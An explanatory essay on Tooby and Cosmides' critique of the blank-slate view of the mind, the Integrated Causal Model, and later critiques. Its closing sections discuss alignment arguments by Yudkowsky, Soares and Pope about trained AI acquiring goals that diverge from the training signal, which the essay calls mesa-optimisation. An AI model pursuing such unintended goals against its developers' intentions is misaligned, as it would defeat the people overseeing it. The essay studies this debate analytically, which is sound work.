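# Tooby and Cosmides' critique of the blank slate and its use in AI alignment debates

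## What was the Standard Social Science Model, and what did Tooby and Cosmides propose instead?

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that the social sciences had spent a century working from a mistaken picture of the human mind. In that picture, a child is born with little more than a general ability to learn, and the surrounding culture supplies the rest. Tooby and Cosmides proposed instead that the mind is a large collection of specialised mechanisms that evolved among hunter-gatherers, and that these mechanisms produce culture as much as they absorb it. The paper is the lead chapter of *The Adapted Mind*, which they edited with the anthropologist Jerome Barkow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, the book brought wide attention to a research programme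 that had taken shape a few years earlier around Tooby, Cosmides and Donald Symons at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

The chapter later drew readers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment, used the chapter's account of how evolution builds minds to reason about minds that engineers might build. The question of how much of human motivation is innate came up again in a later dispute over shard theory, a proposal about how people learn their values.

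The argument relies on only a little evolutionary biology. Organisms pass their design on to their offspring, and random errors (mutations) occasionally alter it. Most alterations are harmful, but a few help the organism or its relatives leave more descendants, and these become more common with each generation until they replace the alternatives. Over long periods, this process, called natural selection, produces adaptations, which are reliably developing features that exist because they solved a recurring problem of survival or reproduction. The eye, with its lens, adjustable pupil and light-sensitive retina, is the standard example. Chance can also spread a useless mutation through a species, but it almost never puts together parts that work as a unit, so biologists explain intricate working machinery in organisms by selection.

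An adaptation need not benefit its bearer today. Agriculture is only about 10,000 years old, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and human ancestors lived as hunter-gatherers for far longer. A person whose mind natural selection fitted to that way of life may well overeat in a city full of fast food.

### How the standard model reasons

The Standard Social Science Model (SSSM) is Tooby and Cosmides' label for the view that culture supplies the content of the mind and that evolution supplies little beyond a general capacity to learn. They reconstruct it as a single argument in ten steps.

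The argument for the Standard Social Science Model starts from the observation that infants are much the same everywhere, while adults differ profoundly from place to place. Genetic differences cannot explain why one people lives so differently from another, because children who grow up in a group other than the one they were born into take on its ways, and whole societies change faster than genes could. A constant cannot explain a variable, the reasoning goes, so an inborn endowment that is the same in every human group cannot be what produces such different adults.

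Child development seems to confirm this. A newborn does not speak, keep promises or know who counts as a cousin, so, the argument goes, these abilities must come from outside. The obvious source is the adults around the child, who already have them. Influence also seems to run only from the group to the individual, since nobody who grew up speaking English invented it or chose it. Clifford Geertz, the American anthropologist whom Tooby and Cosmides treat as the model's leading modern exponent, added a thought experiment in which people without culture would have few useful instincts and almost no intellect.

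In the Standard Social Science Model, culture makes the individual and comes from the group, since the individual mind has already been ruled out as its source. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, held in 1895 that social facts are caused by earlier social facts and not by the states of individual minds. He applied this even to sexual jealousy and a father's love for his children. He called human nature "merely the indeterminate material that the social factor molds and transforms." On this view, psychology's job is to study learning, and the mechanisms it finds must have no content of their own, since otherwise they could not take in every culture equally well.

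Tooby and Cosmides accept the model's first step, that infants everywhere share the same basic design, and say it is the only part they keep unaltered. They explain this shared design genetically, by the effect of sexual reproduction on complex machinery. They also acknowledge the model's moral appeal. Its adherents used it against forced sterilisation, racist immigration laws and legal discrimination, and many scholars came to hear any talk of an evolved human nature as support for such things. Tooby and Cosmides think this confuses the study of a shared human design with behaviour genetics, which studies differences between people and how far these correlate with differences in their genes. An account of a design that all humans share does not describe such differences and cannot be used to rank one group above another.

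Tooby and Cosmides' main objection is that the model's assumptions guarantee its findings. A researcher who assumes that all content in the mind comes from culture, and that whatever is cultural can vary without limit, will find no general laws about the content of human life, whatever the fieldwork turns up. Such a researcher might explain some husbands' jealousy by saying that their culture ties a man's status to his wife's honour. The researcher can nearly always find earlier people in the same society with similar attitudes, so the explanation is easy to confirm and very hard to refute.

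### Did anyone believe it?

The obvious objection is that the SSSM is a straw man. Geertz had already made this point in 1984, eight years before the label existed, when he dismissed the blank slate as a position "which no one of any seriousness holds." Tooby and Cosmides cite the remark and reply that Geertz had dropped the image of a slate but still treated the mind as blank. In his writings, the mind resembles a general-purpose computer that comes without programs and gets them from culture. Such a computer may be very complicated inside and still contribute nothing in particular to what runs on it.

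The passages Tooby and Cosmides quote partly support their description of the model. Durkheim allows that general features of human nature help produce social life, and Geertz says that culture manufactures our emotions out of tendencies we were born with. Neither man thought the newborn mind was empty, but both denied that anything inborn gives a society its particular shape, and this is the claim Tooby and Cosmides need to argue against. They sometimes slip back into talk of slates and wet clay, though, which makes their opponents look sillier than the quotations do.

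Tooby and Cosmides also concede that they are simplifying. They write that compressing so much intellectual history means "doing violence to the specific reality" of hundreds of carefully developed systems of thought, and they acknowledge leaving out the dissenters in sociology, anthropology and economics who never adopted the model. They exempt several branches of psychology by name, including the study of perception and of language. It seems fairest to read the SSSM as a composite of assumptions that many scholars relied on in practice, though few would have endorsed them all as an explicit list.

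### Nature and nurture

Tooby and Cosmides begin their reply to the model by pointing out that evolved features can appear at any point in life. Babies are born without teeth, and breasts develop even later, but neither is learned. So a newborn's lack of some mental ability doesn't show whether the ability comes from learning, maturation, or both.

The claim that a constant cannot explain a variable also fails, because one mechanism gives different outputs when its inputs differ. Some people speak English and others Kikuyu, but on Noam Chomsky's view, which Tooby and Cosmides adopt, every child has the same language-acquisition machinery and the difference lies in what the child hears. Even someone who grew up in total isolation and never spoke had that machinery. Tooby and Cosmides propose to separate the *evolved* level of mechanisms from the *manifest* level of observable behaviour, much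 as geneticists had to separate an organism's genes from its visible traits before their subject could make progress. Anthropologists who searched the record for a society without jealousy, and who declared jealousy cultural when they found one, were looking at the wrong level. An exception shows that the behaviour depends on circumstances, but it does not rule out an evolved mechanism that produces it.

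Tooby and Cosmides also reject the division between genes as the biological influence on a person and the environment as a separate, non-biological one. They argue that the environment's effect on an organism depends on the organism's design, which was shaped by selection. For example, the smell of dung repels people but attracts dung flies. Royal jelly turns a honeybee larva into a queen but has no such effect on a human baby. In alligators, the temperature of the nest determines the sex of the offspring.

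They illustrate the history with a pool table on which three cushions wobble unpredictably and the fourth holds still. In every generation, someone plays a bank shot, bouncing the ball off a cushion towards a pocket. The genes set the direction of the shot, and the environment is the angle of the cushion when the ball arrives. Directions that sink the ball survive into the next generation, and directions that miss die out. After enough generations, every surviving shot is aimed at the one spot on the steady cushion that sends the ball into the pocket. The cushion was there before anyone played, and no gene made it, but selection gave it its role in the result by keeping the shots that used it.

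Tooby and Cosmides argue that development works the same way. Selection favours developmental programs that rely on dependable parts of the world, including other people's speech, a mother's smile and neighbours' knowledge. On this view, social influence is one of the things humans evolved to use.

Tooby and Cosmides therefore distinguish between coherent and incoherent environmentalists. A *coherent* environmentalist who says that surroundings shape behaviour also describes the inborn mechanism that responds to those surroundings, and says which features of them it responds to. An *incoherent* one says that people learn something from their culture without describing the mechanism that lets them learn it. B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by conditioning, counts as coherent because conditioning is a definite mechanism that every animal of the right kind is supposed to have. His opponent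 Chomsky counts as coherent too. Nativists are equally incoherent if they credit behaviour to evolution without describing any mechanism.

Tooby and Cosmides call "innate or learned?" a false choice because all learning depends on some unlearned mechanisms. A full explanation has to cover both what a person learns and the mechanisms that make learning it possible. Nettle (2024), in *Beyond nature versus culture*, starts from the same idea, that organisms are open to social influence because they have evolved mechanisms that allow it.

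The argument is good, but it proves less than Tooby and Cosmides sometimes conclude from it. A single all-purpose learning rule would also be an evolved mechanism with a definite structure, and someone who thought the mind had no other mechanism could still consistently attribute its content to the environment. They acknowledge that once everyone admits the mind has evolved mechanisms, the question is whether these are few and general or many and specialised. To reach their own answer, they also need to argue that a purely general-purpose mind could not do what human minds do.

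### The Integrated Causal Model

Tooby and Cosmides proposed replacing the SSSM with the Integrated Causal Model, or ICM. In this model, natural selection built a set of information-processing mechanisms, many of them specialised for problems such as choosing a mate, acquiring a language, dealing with relatives and cooperating. Solving these problems requires mechanisms that contain a good deal of structure specific to them, so the mechanisms generate some of the content of culture, which reverses the SSSM's direction of explanation on this point. What one person says, makes or does becomes input for the mechanisms in other people, who adopt it, alter it or ignore it. Repeated across a population under particular economic and ecological conditions, this process gives rise to history. The model is "integrated" because Tooby and Cosmides want anthropology to fit with psychology, and psychology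 with biology, as chemistry fits with physics.

On this view the word "culture" has been covering three different things.

*Metaculture* is what all human societies share because the same psychological mechanisms respond to the same recurring features of life. For example, people everywhere explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires, even though beliefs can't be observed directly. Tooby and Cosmides cite studies in which this way of thinking developed in a characteristic pattern between the ages of three and five in North America, Europe, China, Japan and a hunter-gatherer group in Cameroon. A sceptic could answer that children in all those places simply learn to think this way because it predicts the conduct of the people around them rather well. Tooby and Cosmides reply that the same conduct fits many other theories, so something in the children must steer them all to this one.

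They go on to argue that these shared assumptions make cultural differences learnable. When an adult points at a cup and says "cup", the word might mean the handle, the porcelain, the tea, or only that cup. Young children usually guess right because they assume that a new word names a whole object and extends to other objects of the same type. They cannot have learned that assumption from the local culture, because they need it to start learning the culture. Cultural variety therefore depends on universals, although more of one had seemed to mean less of the other.

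*Evoked culture* arises when the same mechanisms meet different conditions. Tooby and Cosmides illustrate it with a thought experiment in which aliens replace every human with a jukebox. The jukeboxes are identical, each with thousands of songs, a clock, a device that registers location, and a circuit that picks a song by place and time. Every machine in Rio plays one song, while every machine in Beijing plays another. The songs change over the years, and a jukebox that moves from Rio to Beijing soon plays the same songs as the machines there. An observer would see local customs, fashions and assimilation, even though no jukebox has learned anything from another. As a human example, they suggest that hunter-gatherer groups may differ in their attitudes to sharing food because ecological conditions evoke those attitudes directly.

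*Epidemiological culture* consists of ideas and practices that pass from person to person, which is closest to the ordinary meaning of "culture". Tooby and Cosmides dislike the term "transmission" because it suggests that other people put ideas into a child's mind, when they are mostly just going about their business. The child sees a sample of what they do, and the child's own mental mechanisms infer the ideas behind it. Ideas spread if they are easy to reconstruct and seem worth having, and otherwise die out. Tooby and Cosmides also attribute the benefit of culture to this process, since a useful technique is hard to discover alone but easy to share.

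The three can work together. A drought might evoke new attitudes in everyone it affects. Those attitudes might make people receptive to ideas that nobody had cared for before, and those ideas could then spread by word of mouth.

### How the model stands now

The fullest recent assessment, Nettle and Heintz's *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, is sympathetic. The chapter, written for a forthcoming Oxford handbook, reports no major disagreements with the ICM but calls the 1992 statement of it incomplete. It also addresses a misunderstanding. Some critics, including Levy in 2004, have taken evolutionary psychology to predict that cultures will not vary much, which the obvious variation among cultures would refute. The jukebox example probably contributes to this misreading, since readers often take it for the whole theory. Nettle and Heintz think that is unfair,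 and the text supports them, because Tooby and Cosmides themselves call the example unrealistically extreme.

Nettle and Heintz find the jukebox too limited a model of how cultures come to differ. Experience alters the mechanisms themselves. Learning to read, for example, repurposes brain circuits for recognising objects to recognise letters. People also affect one another, so two communities that start out almost the same can end up very different. Inventions such as writing change the environment in which the next generation thinks. Nettle and Heintz also doubt that evoked and epidemiological culture can be separated as neatly as the original chapter suggests, because every case they examine involves both. For example, a child picks up a particular language from the neighbours, but can speak at all only because of mental machinery that the neighbours trigger rather than supply.

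They are most surprised that the chapter leaves out norms. The words "norm" and "normative" never appear in it, although much of what anthropologists study is people's sense that they *ought* to do things the local way, and their disapproval of anyone who doesn't.

Nettle and Heintz say that, as a general claim, the ICM is close to a truism, because traditions exist only if minds keep them going, so the properties of minds must matter. Its value therefore depends on how useful it is in research, and kinship is one of their test cases. Systems of words for relatives vary enormously, and anthropologists long used them as proof that culture is independent of biology. Yet the systems on record are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. None has a single word covering sons and mothers-in-law, and none separates nieces from nephews while lumping brothers and sisters together. Researchers can generate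 much of the variety from a short list of distinctions, such as sex, relative age and the link between parent and child, which societies weight differently. Nettle and Heintz think researchers have to settle case by case how tightly evolved psychology constrains a given tradition, and someone who expected the constraints to be weak nearly everywhere could still accept the model.

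## Why did they think a general-purpose learner could not do what humans do?

Tooby and Cosmides expected evolved psychology to constrain culture heavily because they thought a mind without much built-in structure could not work at all. They wrote that the SSSM "requires an impossible psychology," meaning a mind made up entirely of general-purpose mechanisms, such as conditioning, that work the same way whatever the subject matter. They argued that such a mind could not learn a language, read an emotion from a face or choose a mate, and that natural selection could therefore never have produced it.

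Tooby and Cosmides judge theories of the mind by what they call the solvability criterion: a proposed mechanism must be able to produce the behaviour we observe under the conditions people really face. The claim that children learn their culture "through imitation and generalization" fails because it describes no definite mechanism to test. Researchers studying language acquisition had already used this method, asking whether a given kind of learner could work out the grammar of a child's language from the sentences the child hears. When the answer was no, they could discard a whole family of theories at once.

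A second test, the evolvability criterion, is whether the same design could have handled everything hunter-gatherers had to do to leave descendants, under the conditions they actually lived in. A theory of grammar learning fails this test if it relies on parents to correct their children's grammar, because parents generally don't.

Tooby and Cosmides never denied that people have some general abilities. Their earlier paper, *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*, allowed for "whatever domain-general mechanisms may exist", and the 1992 chapter calls the ability to form associations very useful. They argue that such abilities achieve little unless they work alongside domain-specific mechanisms, which have built-in structure suited to one kind of problem. It is easy to argue against a mind with only general mechanisms, since even Skinner's animals had innate hunger and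 thirst. But Tooby and Cosmides say their arguments also defeat a general learner with a few such drives added, and this is the claim that needs testing.

### What counts as a mistake

Trial-and-error learning needs some way to tell an error from a success. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that no single standard works in every domain. Having sex with a close relative and refusing to help one are both mistakes in evolutionary terms, so a learner that generalised from the first to "avoid relatives" would go wrong in the second. The mistake is different again in trade, where it is paying and getting nothing back, and near a hungry lion, where it is being within reach. The successes all tend to leave more copies of a person's genes in later generations, but nobody can perceive that when choosing. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind needs as many domain-specific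 mechanisms as there are domains with incompatible standards of success.

That conclusion goes further than the premises. In a 1995 review of *The Adapted Mind*, published under the same title, the philosopher Kim Sterelny answered a similar argument with an example from sport. Good cricket and good rugby require different qualities, yet nobody infers that people have a separate evolved mechanism for judging each. The argument does establish that general learning cannot supply its own standards. But one learning process could still serve many standards if the body gave it different signals of success and failure, such as pain, sweetness and relief from hunger.

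### What nobody lives long enough to learn

People cannot reliably learn some of the facts that matter for reproduction from their own experience. Someone who learned about snakes by trial and error might not survive the first error, and no individual could follow the effects of inbreeding through enough families to notice the pattern. Natural selection can favor useful behavior without anyone noticing why it helps. If people who were wary of snakes left more descendants, the wariness spread.

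Cosmides and Tooby's most detailed example is help between relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when

C < r × B

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related. Costs and benefits are in units of reproductive success, and r is one half for full siblings.

Suppose a girl would lose three units of reproductive success by helping her brother, and he would gain four. For each child, a sibling's gain or loss counts half as much as their own. The brother's gain is therefore worth only two to the girl, less than the three she would lose, so selection favours girls who decline. Her loss counts as one and a half to him, less than the four he would gain, so selection favours brothers who press her to help. Their mother is equally related to both children, so the gain of four outweighs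 the loss of three, and selection favours mothers who press the girl as well. The girl cannot observe any of these quantities, and the people best placed to teach her have evolved to teach her the wrong rule for her.

This argument works well for preferences whose consequences appear generations later, but it is much weaker for skills such as making fire, where failure is obvious at once. Hamilton's rule describes what selection favours, not a calculation that anyone's brain must perform. A rough built-in fondness for whoever was around in childhood might approximate the rule well enough.

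### Too many possibilities

Tooby and Cosmides use figures like these to illustrate *combinatorial explosion*, the way possibilities multiply with each further choice. Suppose a person can do only one of 100 things each minute. There are 10,000 possible sequences of behaviour after two minutes, a million after three, a trillion after six and 10^120 after an hour. A computer that had checked a trillion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^30. Tooby and Cosmides point out that most of the sequences would kill the person within hours, days or weeks.

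Learning runs into the same difficulty, because any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars. Artificial intelligence researchers found in practice that a program could not even move a few blocks around until they had given it a good deal of knowledge about blocks. Tooby and Cosmides call this difficulty the *frame problem*, a name first used for the narrower problem of how a program can work out what an action leaves unchanged. In their usage, a frame is a set of assumptions about what kinds of things there are, which of them matter and what would count as success. A spectator at a football match could see solid objects moving through space or two teams with opposed goals, and the scene alone does not determine which. A programmer can supply a machine's first frames, but Tooby and Cosmides argue that only natural selection can supply an animal's.

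They also explain why generality has a drawback. A frog can catch insects with a simple detector because insects share features that animals as a whole do not. As the class of problems widens, fewer things are true of every problem in it, so a mechanism for solving them can have fewer assumptions built in. A mechanism that had to work in any conceivable universe could have almost none.

Chess suggests that a huge number of possibilities does not by itself rule out a general-purpose learner. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games, which happens to match the figure for an hour of behaviour. Yet people play chess well, and Cosmides and Tooby themselves think it highly unlikely that the mind has procedures dedicated to it. AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, became far better than any human by playing against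 itself. Both people and AlphaZero learn which sequences of moves are worth examining, so they don't have to examine them all.

Combinatorial explosion rules out blind search, but it leaves open how much of the guidance is inborn. Sterelny says that a learner can be "biased without being bounded". Its initial settings can lead it to try some hypotheses early without ruling out the rest. Such a bias is built-in structure, as Tooby and Cosmides require, but the learner need not have a separate one for each domain. AlphaZero's engineers had to give it the rules and a definition of winning, so the earlier argument about mistakes still applies to it.

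### The experiments on cheating

Cosmides looked for one domain-specific mechanism in the laboratory, using the Wason selection task, a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In a typical abstract version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The subject has to say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule holds. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of subjects get this right, and many overlook the 7.

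People do much better when the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol has to be over eighteen, and the cards show a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. They check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The logic is the same as before, so the improvement must come from the content of the rule.

Familiarity with drinking ages was one possible explanation. In experiments published in 1989, Cosmides tested it with rules from imaginary societies, such as a rule that a man may eat cassava root only if he has a tattoo on his face. The story presented the root as a benefit and the tattoo as the requirement for getting it. Roughly three quarters of subjects chose the cards that would expose a cheat. When an equally strange rule did not describe an exchange, subjects did only about as well as on the abstract task. Cosmides inferred that people have an evolved mechanism for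 spotting cheats in *social contracts*, arrangements in which someone must give something up or meet a requirement to receive a benefit. She reasoned that cooperation for mutual benefit could not have evolved without some such ability, because cheats would have exploited those who cooperated.

The philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology: The Burdens of Proof*, accepts that these results count against the familiarity explanation but denies that they defeat the main rival to Cosmides' theory. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed that people learn general patterns of reasoning from everyday life, including one for permission: to do A, you must first satisfy condition P. That pattern fits both the drinking rule and the cassava rule. Cosmides tried to separate the two theories by saying that only rules with costs and benefits improve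 performance, but she also counted "meeting a requirement" as a cost, and nearly every permission involves a requirement. Lloyd points out that a requirement need not be a cost. For example, people may give blood if they are HIV-negative, but being HIV-negative is not a cost to them.

Lloyd's more damaging point is that when the evidence fit both an inborn mechanism and a learned one, Cosmides preferred the inborn one because she thought evolutionary theory had already shown that general learning could not produce adaptive behaviour. If so, the experiments are not independent evidence for the impossible-psychology argument, because her reading of them depends on that argument.

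Experiments that Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug published in 1992, which Lloyd herself describes, partly support Cosmides. They varied whose side the subject took and whether the other party could cheat. A social contract alone did not improve performance, but subjects did well when they took the side of someone whom the other party could cheat. This result contradicts Cosmides' original prediction but fits the central role her theory gave to looking for cheats, and Lloyd grants that it favours part of Cosmides' hypothesis. It does not show where the ability comes from. Children might acquire it as they learn to see things from another person's point of view. Lloyd suggests finding out which experiences matter for such reasoning, and then checking whether people in cultures that differ in those experiences also reason differently.

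Sterelny doubts that the selection task provides the right kind of evidence for a specialised mechanism. The case for specialised machinery in vision is that people easily do something extremely hard. The selection task, by contrast, is logically trivial, and the surprise is that people fail at it except on certain topics. This needs explaining, but it does not show that a general mechanism could not reason about exchange. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) also point out in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* that researchers who share Tooby and Cosmides' assumptions disagree about which mental processes produce the results.

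### A few mechanisms or many?

Tooby and Cosmides think that human flexibility comes from having a larger number of specialised mechanisms than other animals. A mind with separate modules for faces, tools, grammar, friendship and so on can handle more kinds of problem than a mind with only some of these. They add that such a mind loses nothing, because any useful general strategy can operate alongside the specialised ones.

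Kayaks are a problem for this view. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson describe the kayaks Arctic peoples used to hunt seals, which sometimes weighed less than 15 kilograms and could keep up a speed of 7 knots. A builder has to choose the frame, the joints, the kind of animal skin and the season in which to take it, and very few combinations work. Natural selection could not have built an inborn "kayak module" to narrow the search, because environments vary too much from place to place and change too quickly, and because the same human psychology also had to work for making oil lamps, snow houses, reed rafts and blowguns.

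Boyd and Richerson answer that a whole population carried out the search. Most people copied the boats around them, a few made small improvements, and later builders copied those. Tooby and Cosmides had dismissed the idea that useful knowledge "comes from the social world" as a shell game, since somebody must have discovered the knowledge in the first place. On Boyd and Richerson's account, many people each discovered a little of it. But people who copy what they cannot evaluate will also pick up harmful beliefs.

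Boyd and Richerson still agree with much of the 1992 chapter. They think cultural learning requires a rich inborn "guidance system", which lets a child understand objects and materials, judge whose boat is best, and see that a boat that floats is better than one that sinks. But this system has to be broad enough to support technologies that no ancestor had encountered. The disagreement is therefore about how specific the inborn structure is, which the combinatorial argument does not settle.

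Nettle and Scott-Phillips describe the assumption that the mind is specialised as a gambit that could turn out to be wrong. Biologists have found it convenient to divide the problem of leaving descendants into parts such as mate choice, social exchange and parental care, and to build a theory of each. Tooby and Cosmides assumed that the mind has matching parts, but natural selection need not have divided the mind that way. A few powerful mechanisms that each help with many problems would also be adaptations. Nettle and Scott-Phillips do not endorse that alternative, because they doubt that such mechanisms could do everything minds do without further constraints. They also note that generality is relative, since no one thinks the same mechanism lets people learn to dance and gives them a suntan.

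Cosmides and Tooby later gave more attention to how people deal with novelty. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they distinguish *dedicated* intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from *improvisational* intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. They accept that humans have both and call the existence of improvisational intelligence a profound puzzle. They suggest that it comes from many dedicated programs together with extra machinery that controls how temporary or local information interacts within the mind. Machinery that did this for every subject would be rather general, so the proposal concedes something to defenders of general-purpose learning.

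### Language as a test

In 1992 language looked like the best evidence for specialised learning. Tooby and Cosmides pointed to the "still unsuccessful effort" to build machines that could understand, acquire and produce speech anywhere near as well as humans. They also wrote that theories of language learning without procedures specialised for grammar had repeatedly proved inadequate. They considered the need for built-in content "a logical inevitability". They were especially dismissive of connectionism, the study of simple artificial networks that learn from examples, which they saw as the latest attempt to escape that need.

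Today's language models descend from those networks, and they write and converse fluently. A model starts with random connection strengths and repeatedly adjusts them to get better at predicting the next piece of a text. Its designers build in no nouns, verbs or rules of syntax, and engineers use much the same design for images. The network's structure and learning rule still give it some bias, but its success refutes the claim that no learner can learn a language without specialised grammatical machinery.

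The solvability criterion is a harder test, because it concerns what a child could learn in a child's circumstances. The largest models train on trillions of words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million by about the age of 13. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training data, or 10 million in a smaller category. One of its tests uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The best models pick the grammatical sentence more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A child-sized amount of text therefore contains much more usable evidence about grammar than the 1992 argument implied.

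These models still don't learn under the same conditions as a child. They can go through the same text many times, whereas most children have mastered the basic grammar of their language by about five, after hearing far fewer than 100 million words. Children also have people to talk to and objects to look at, which a model trained only on text lacks. Even if the models show that general methods can learn grammar, children may learn it another way. Tooby and Cosmides held that human languages have the structure they do because human minds produce them. They could also reply, then, that a model trained on English text is learning from the output of those minds, and that its success would not explain why languages came to have that structure.

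Tooby and Cosmides wrote that the problems no general strategy can solve include "at a minimum all motivational problems", and in 1994 they complained that psychologists had concentrated on how people acquire knowledge and neglected how they decide what to do. Language models offer little evidence for or against this part of the argument, because their developers decide what counts as an error, both in basic training, where it is a poor prediction of the next piece of text, and in later training. A model can learn from text that parents love their children and that people fear snakes, which helps it predict what people will write, but it does not follow that the model loves or fears anything.

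A newborn's first standards of good and bad must come from evolution, since no engineer supplies them, but this doesn't settle how detailed they are. They might be a few broad likes and dislikes that learning attaches to many things, or something closer to Tooby and Cosmides' long list of separate motives, such as those for jealousy, friendship and parenthood. Sterelny finds it plausible that evolution shaped human emotions, including sexual jealousy, but he doubts that jealousy is a specialised system in the way that vision is. He writes, "Preference structures can have an evolutionary history without being domain specific".

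## What did Yudkowsky take from the chapter in reasoning about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In the late 2000s he wrote the Sequences, several hundred blog essays on reasoning, evolution and AI that many people in alignment read early on. He cites Tooby and Cosmides' chapter in a 2002 paper and in two of the essays, and in a third essay he makes one of their arguments without mentioning them.

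### AI research as a blank-slate science

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, applied the critique of the SSSM to AI research. He complained that "blank-slate, tabula-rasa concepts" had entered the field from the social sciences. The result, in his view, was "physics envy". Project after project had treated one idea, such as logical deduction or parallel processing, as the secret of intelligence, and researchers dropped each idea when the next came along. He quoted Tooby and Cosmides on why physics was the wrong model. They argued that physicists can hope for simple laws, but evolution builds organisms out of many dissimilar parts, so understanding an organism requires working out what each part does.

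Most of the mechanisms Tooby and Cosmides listed deal with problems in the outside world, but Yudkowsky stressed parts that do jobs inside the mind. He compared these parts to the heart, which supplies oxygen for every activity and isn't specialised for any one, such as chasing prey. He thought the builders of an AI would have to design such parts and fit them together. He saw neural networks as useful tools that could be trained on many problems, but not as a substitute for that work.

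AI researchers have done well without designing the complicated machinery that Yudkowsky expected somebody would have to design. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher and one of the main developers of shard theory, points out in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also learns to process audio and navigate games with almost no changes. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a trained transformer is enormously complicated inside, but nobody designed that complexity.

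### From taste buds to training

The most important idea for alignment that Yudkowsky took from the chapter was Tooby and Cosmides' claim that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Suppose Susan salts her eggs. Someone who sees people as fitness-maximisers will ask how the salt helps her reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism, if any, gives people a taste for salt, and how it suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, when most human evolution took place. Selection acted on Susan's ancestors and left her with the mechanism, which alone produces her behaviour now. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that some evolved mechanisms pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but they thought it was probably impossible to build any computational system with the goal of maximising its fitness.

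Yudkowsky opens *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) with Tooby and Cosmides' sentence, repeats it twice and cites the chapter. His example is the taste for sugar and fat, which led people to scarce and valuable food 50,000 years ago. A scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything available then, and people like it even more. Nobody who was deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. He also compares taste buds to a screwdriver. The designer meant it to turn screws, but that purpose exists only in the designer's head, and a Phillips screwdriver won't change shape to fit a flat slot.

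The essay doesn't mention AI, but its idea carries over. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's connection strengths to improve its score. In the analogy, training stands for natural selection, the score for fitness, and the network for Susan. Training keeps whatever raised the score. That could include a goal that went with high scores during training but produces other results afterwards, as the taste for sugar did. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues coined the term *mesa-optimisation* for cases where the trained network itself searches for ways to reach a goal. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives an everyday example in which evolution supplied the hunger, and the hungry person worked out how to open the fridge and find the cheese.

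Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, built "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, around the analogy. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases them as arguing that you can know what process produced a mind and still have little idea what it will want outside the conditions that process worked in. In his paraphrase, nobody could easily have predicted ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception from the workings of natural selection, and developers are no better placed to predict what a trained AI will want. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares stressed the role of technology. A liking for sweet and fatty food served people well until they could invent Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to fail in the same way once those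 systems have many more options.

This goes well beyond what Tooby and Cosmides said, and Soares himself separates the two steps in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The first claim is that humans don't literally aim at genetic fitness and often trade it away for other things. The second is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The chapter supports the first claim, but the second needs its own evidence, as does the assumption that training would leave an AI caring about goodness only in that way.

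### Is evolution the right comparison?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a bad model of AI training. The animals of one generation learn throughout their lives, over billions of small steps in total. Then they die and their learning is lost, and natural selection has only slightly changed which traits are common in the next generation. So selection can adjust the starting point and the learning process, but never what an animal has learned. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that will later act, which makes it much more like learning within one life. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Pope added that brains and language models learn in similar ways, first by doing a great deal of prediction of what comes next and then from a smaller amount of reward that steers what they have learned.

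Developers can also do things that natural selection could not. As one reader summarised Pope's *My objections*, evolution could not discourage a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can test a model on new cases and penalise behaviour they don't like. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness to adopt as a goal, while human values appear throughout a language model's training text. Tooby and Cosmides' explanation supports Pope's argument. If people don't pursue fitness because no mind could have that goal, their failure to pursue it is little evidence about goals that a mind can have, such as following a user's instructions.

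Pope's objection weakens the analogy a good deal, but the problem remains, because learning within a lifetime, the comparison he prefers, also produces a learner that wants something other than what the training signal measured. Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, pointed out to him that people don't devote themselves to whatever sets off their brain's reward circuits. Pope agrees and thinks this is good news. Someone who cares about geese doesn't switch to cocaine just because it is more rewarding, and he expects that a model trained on human ratings won't care only about getting high ratings. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* notes that Pope is arguing that evolution supports no one's side, including his own.

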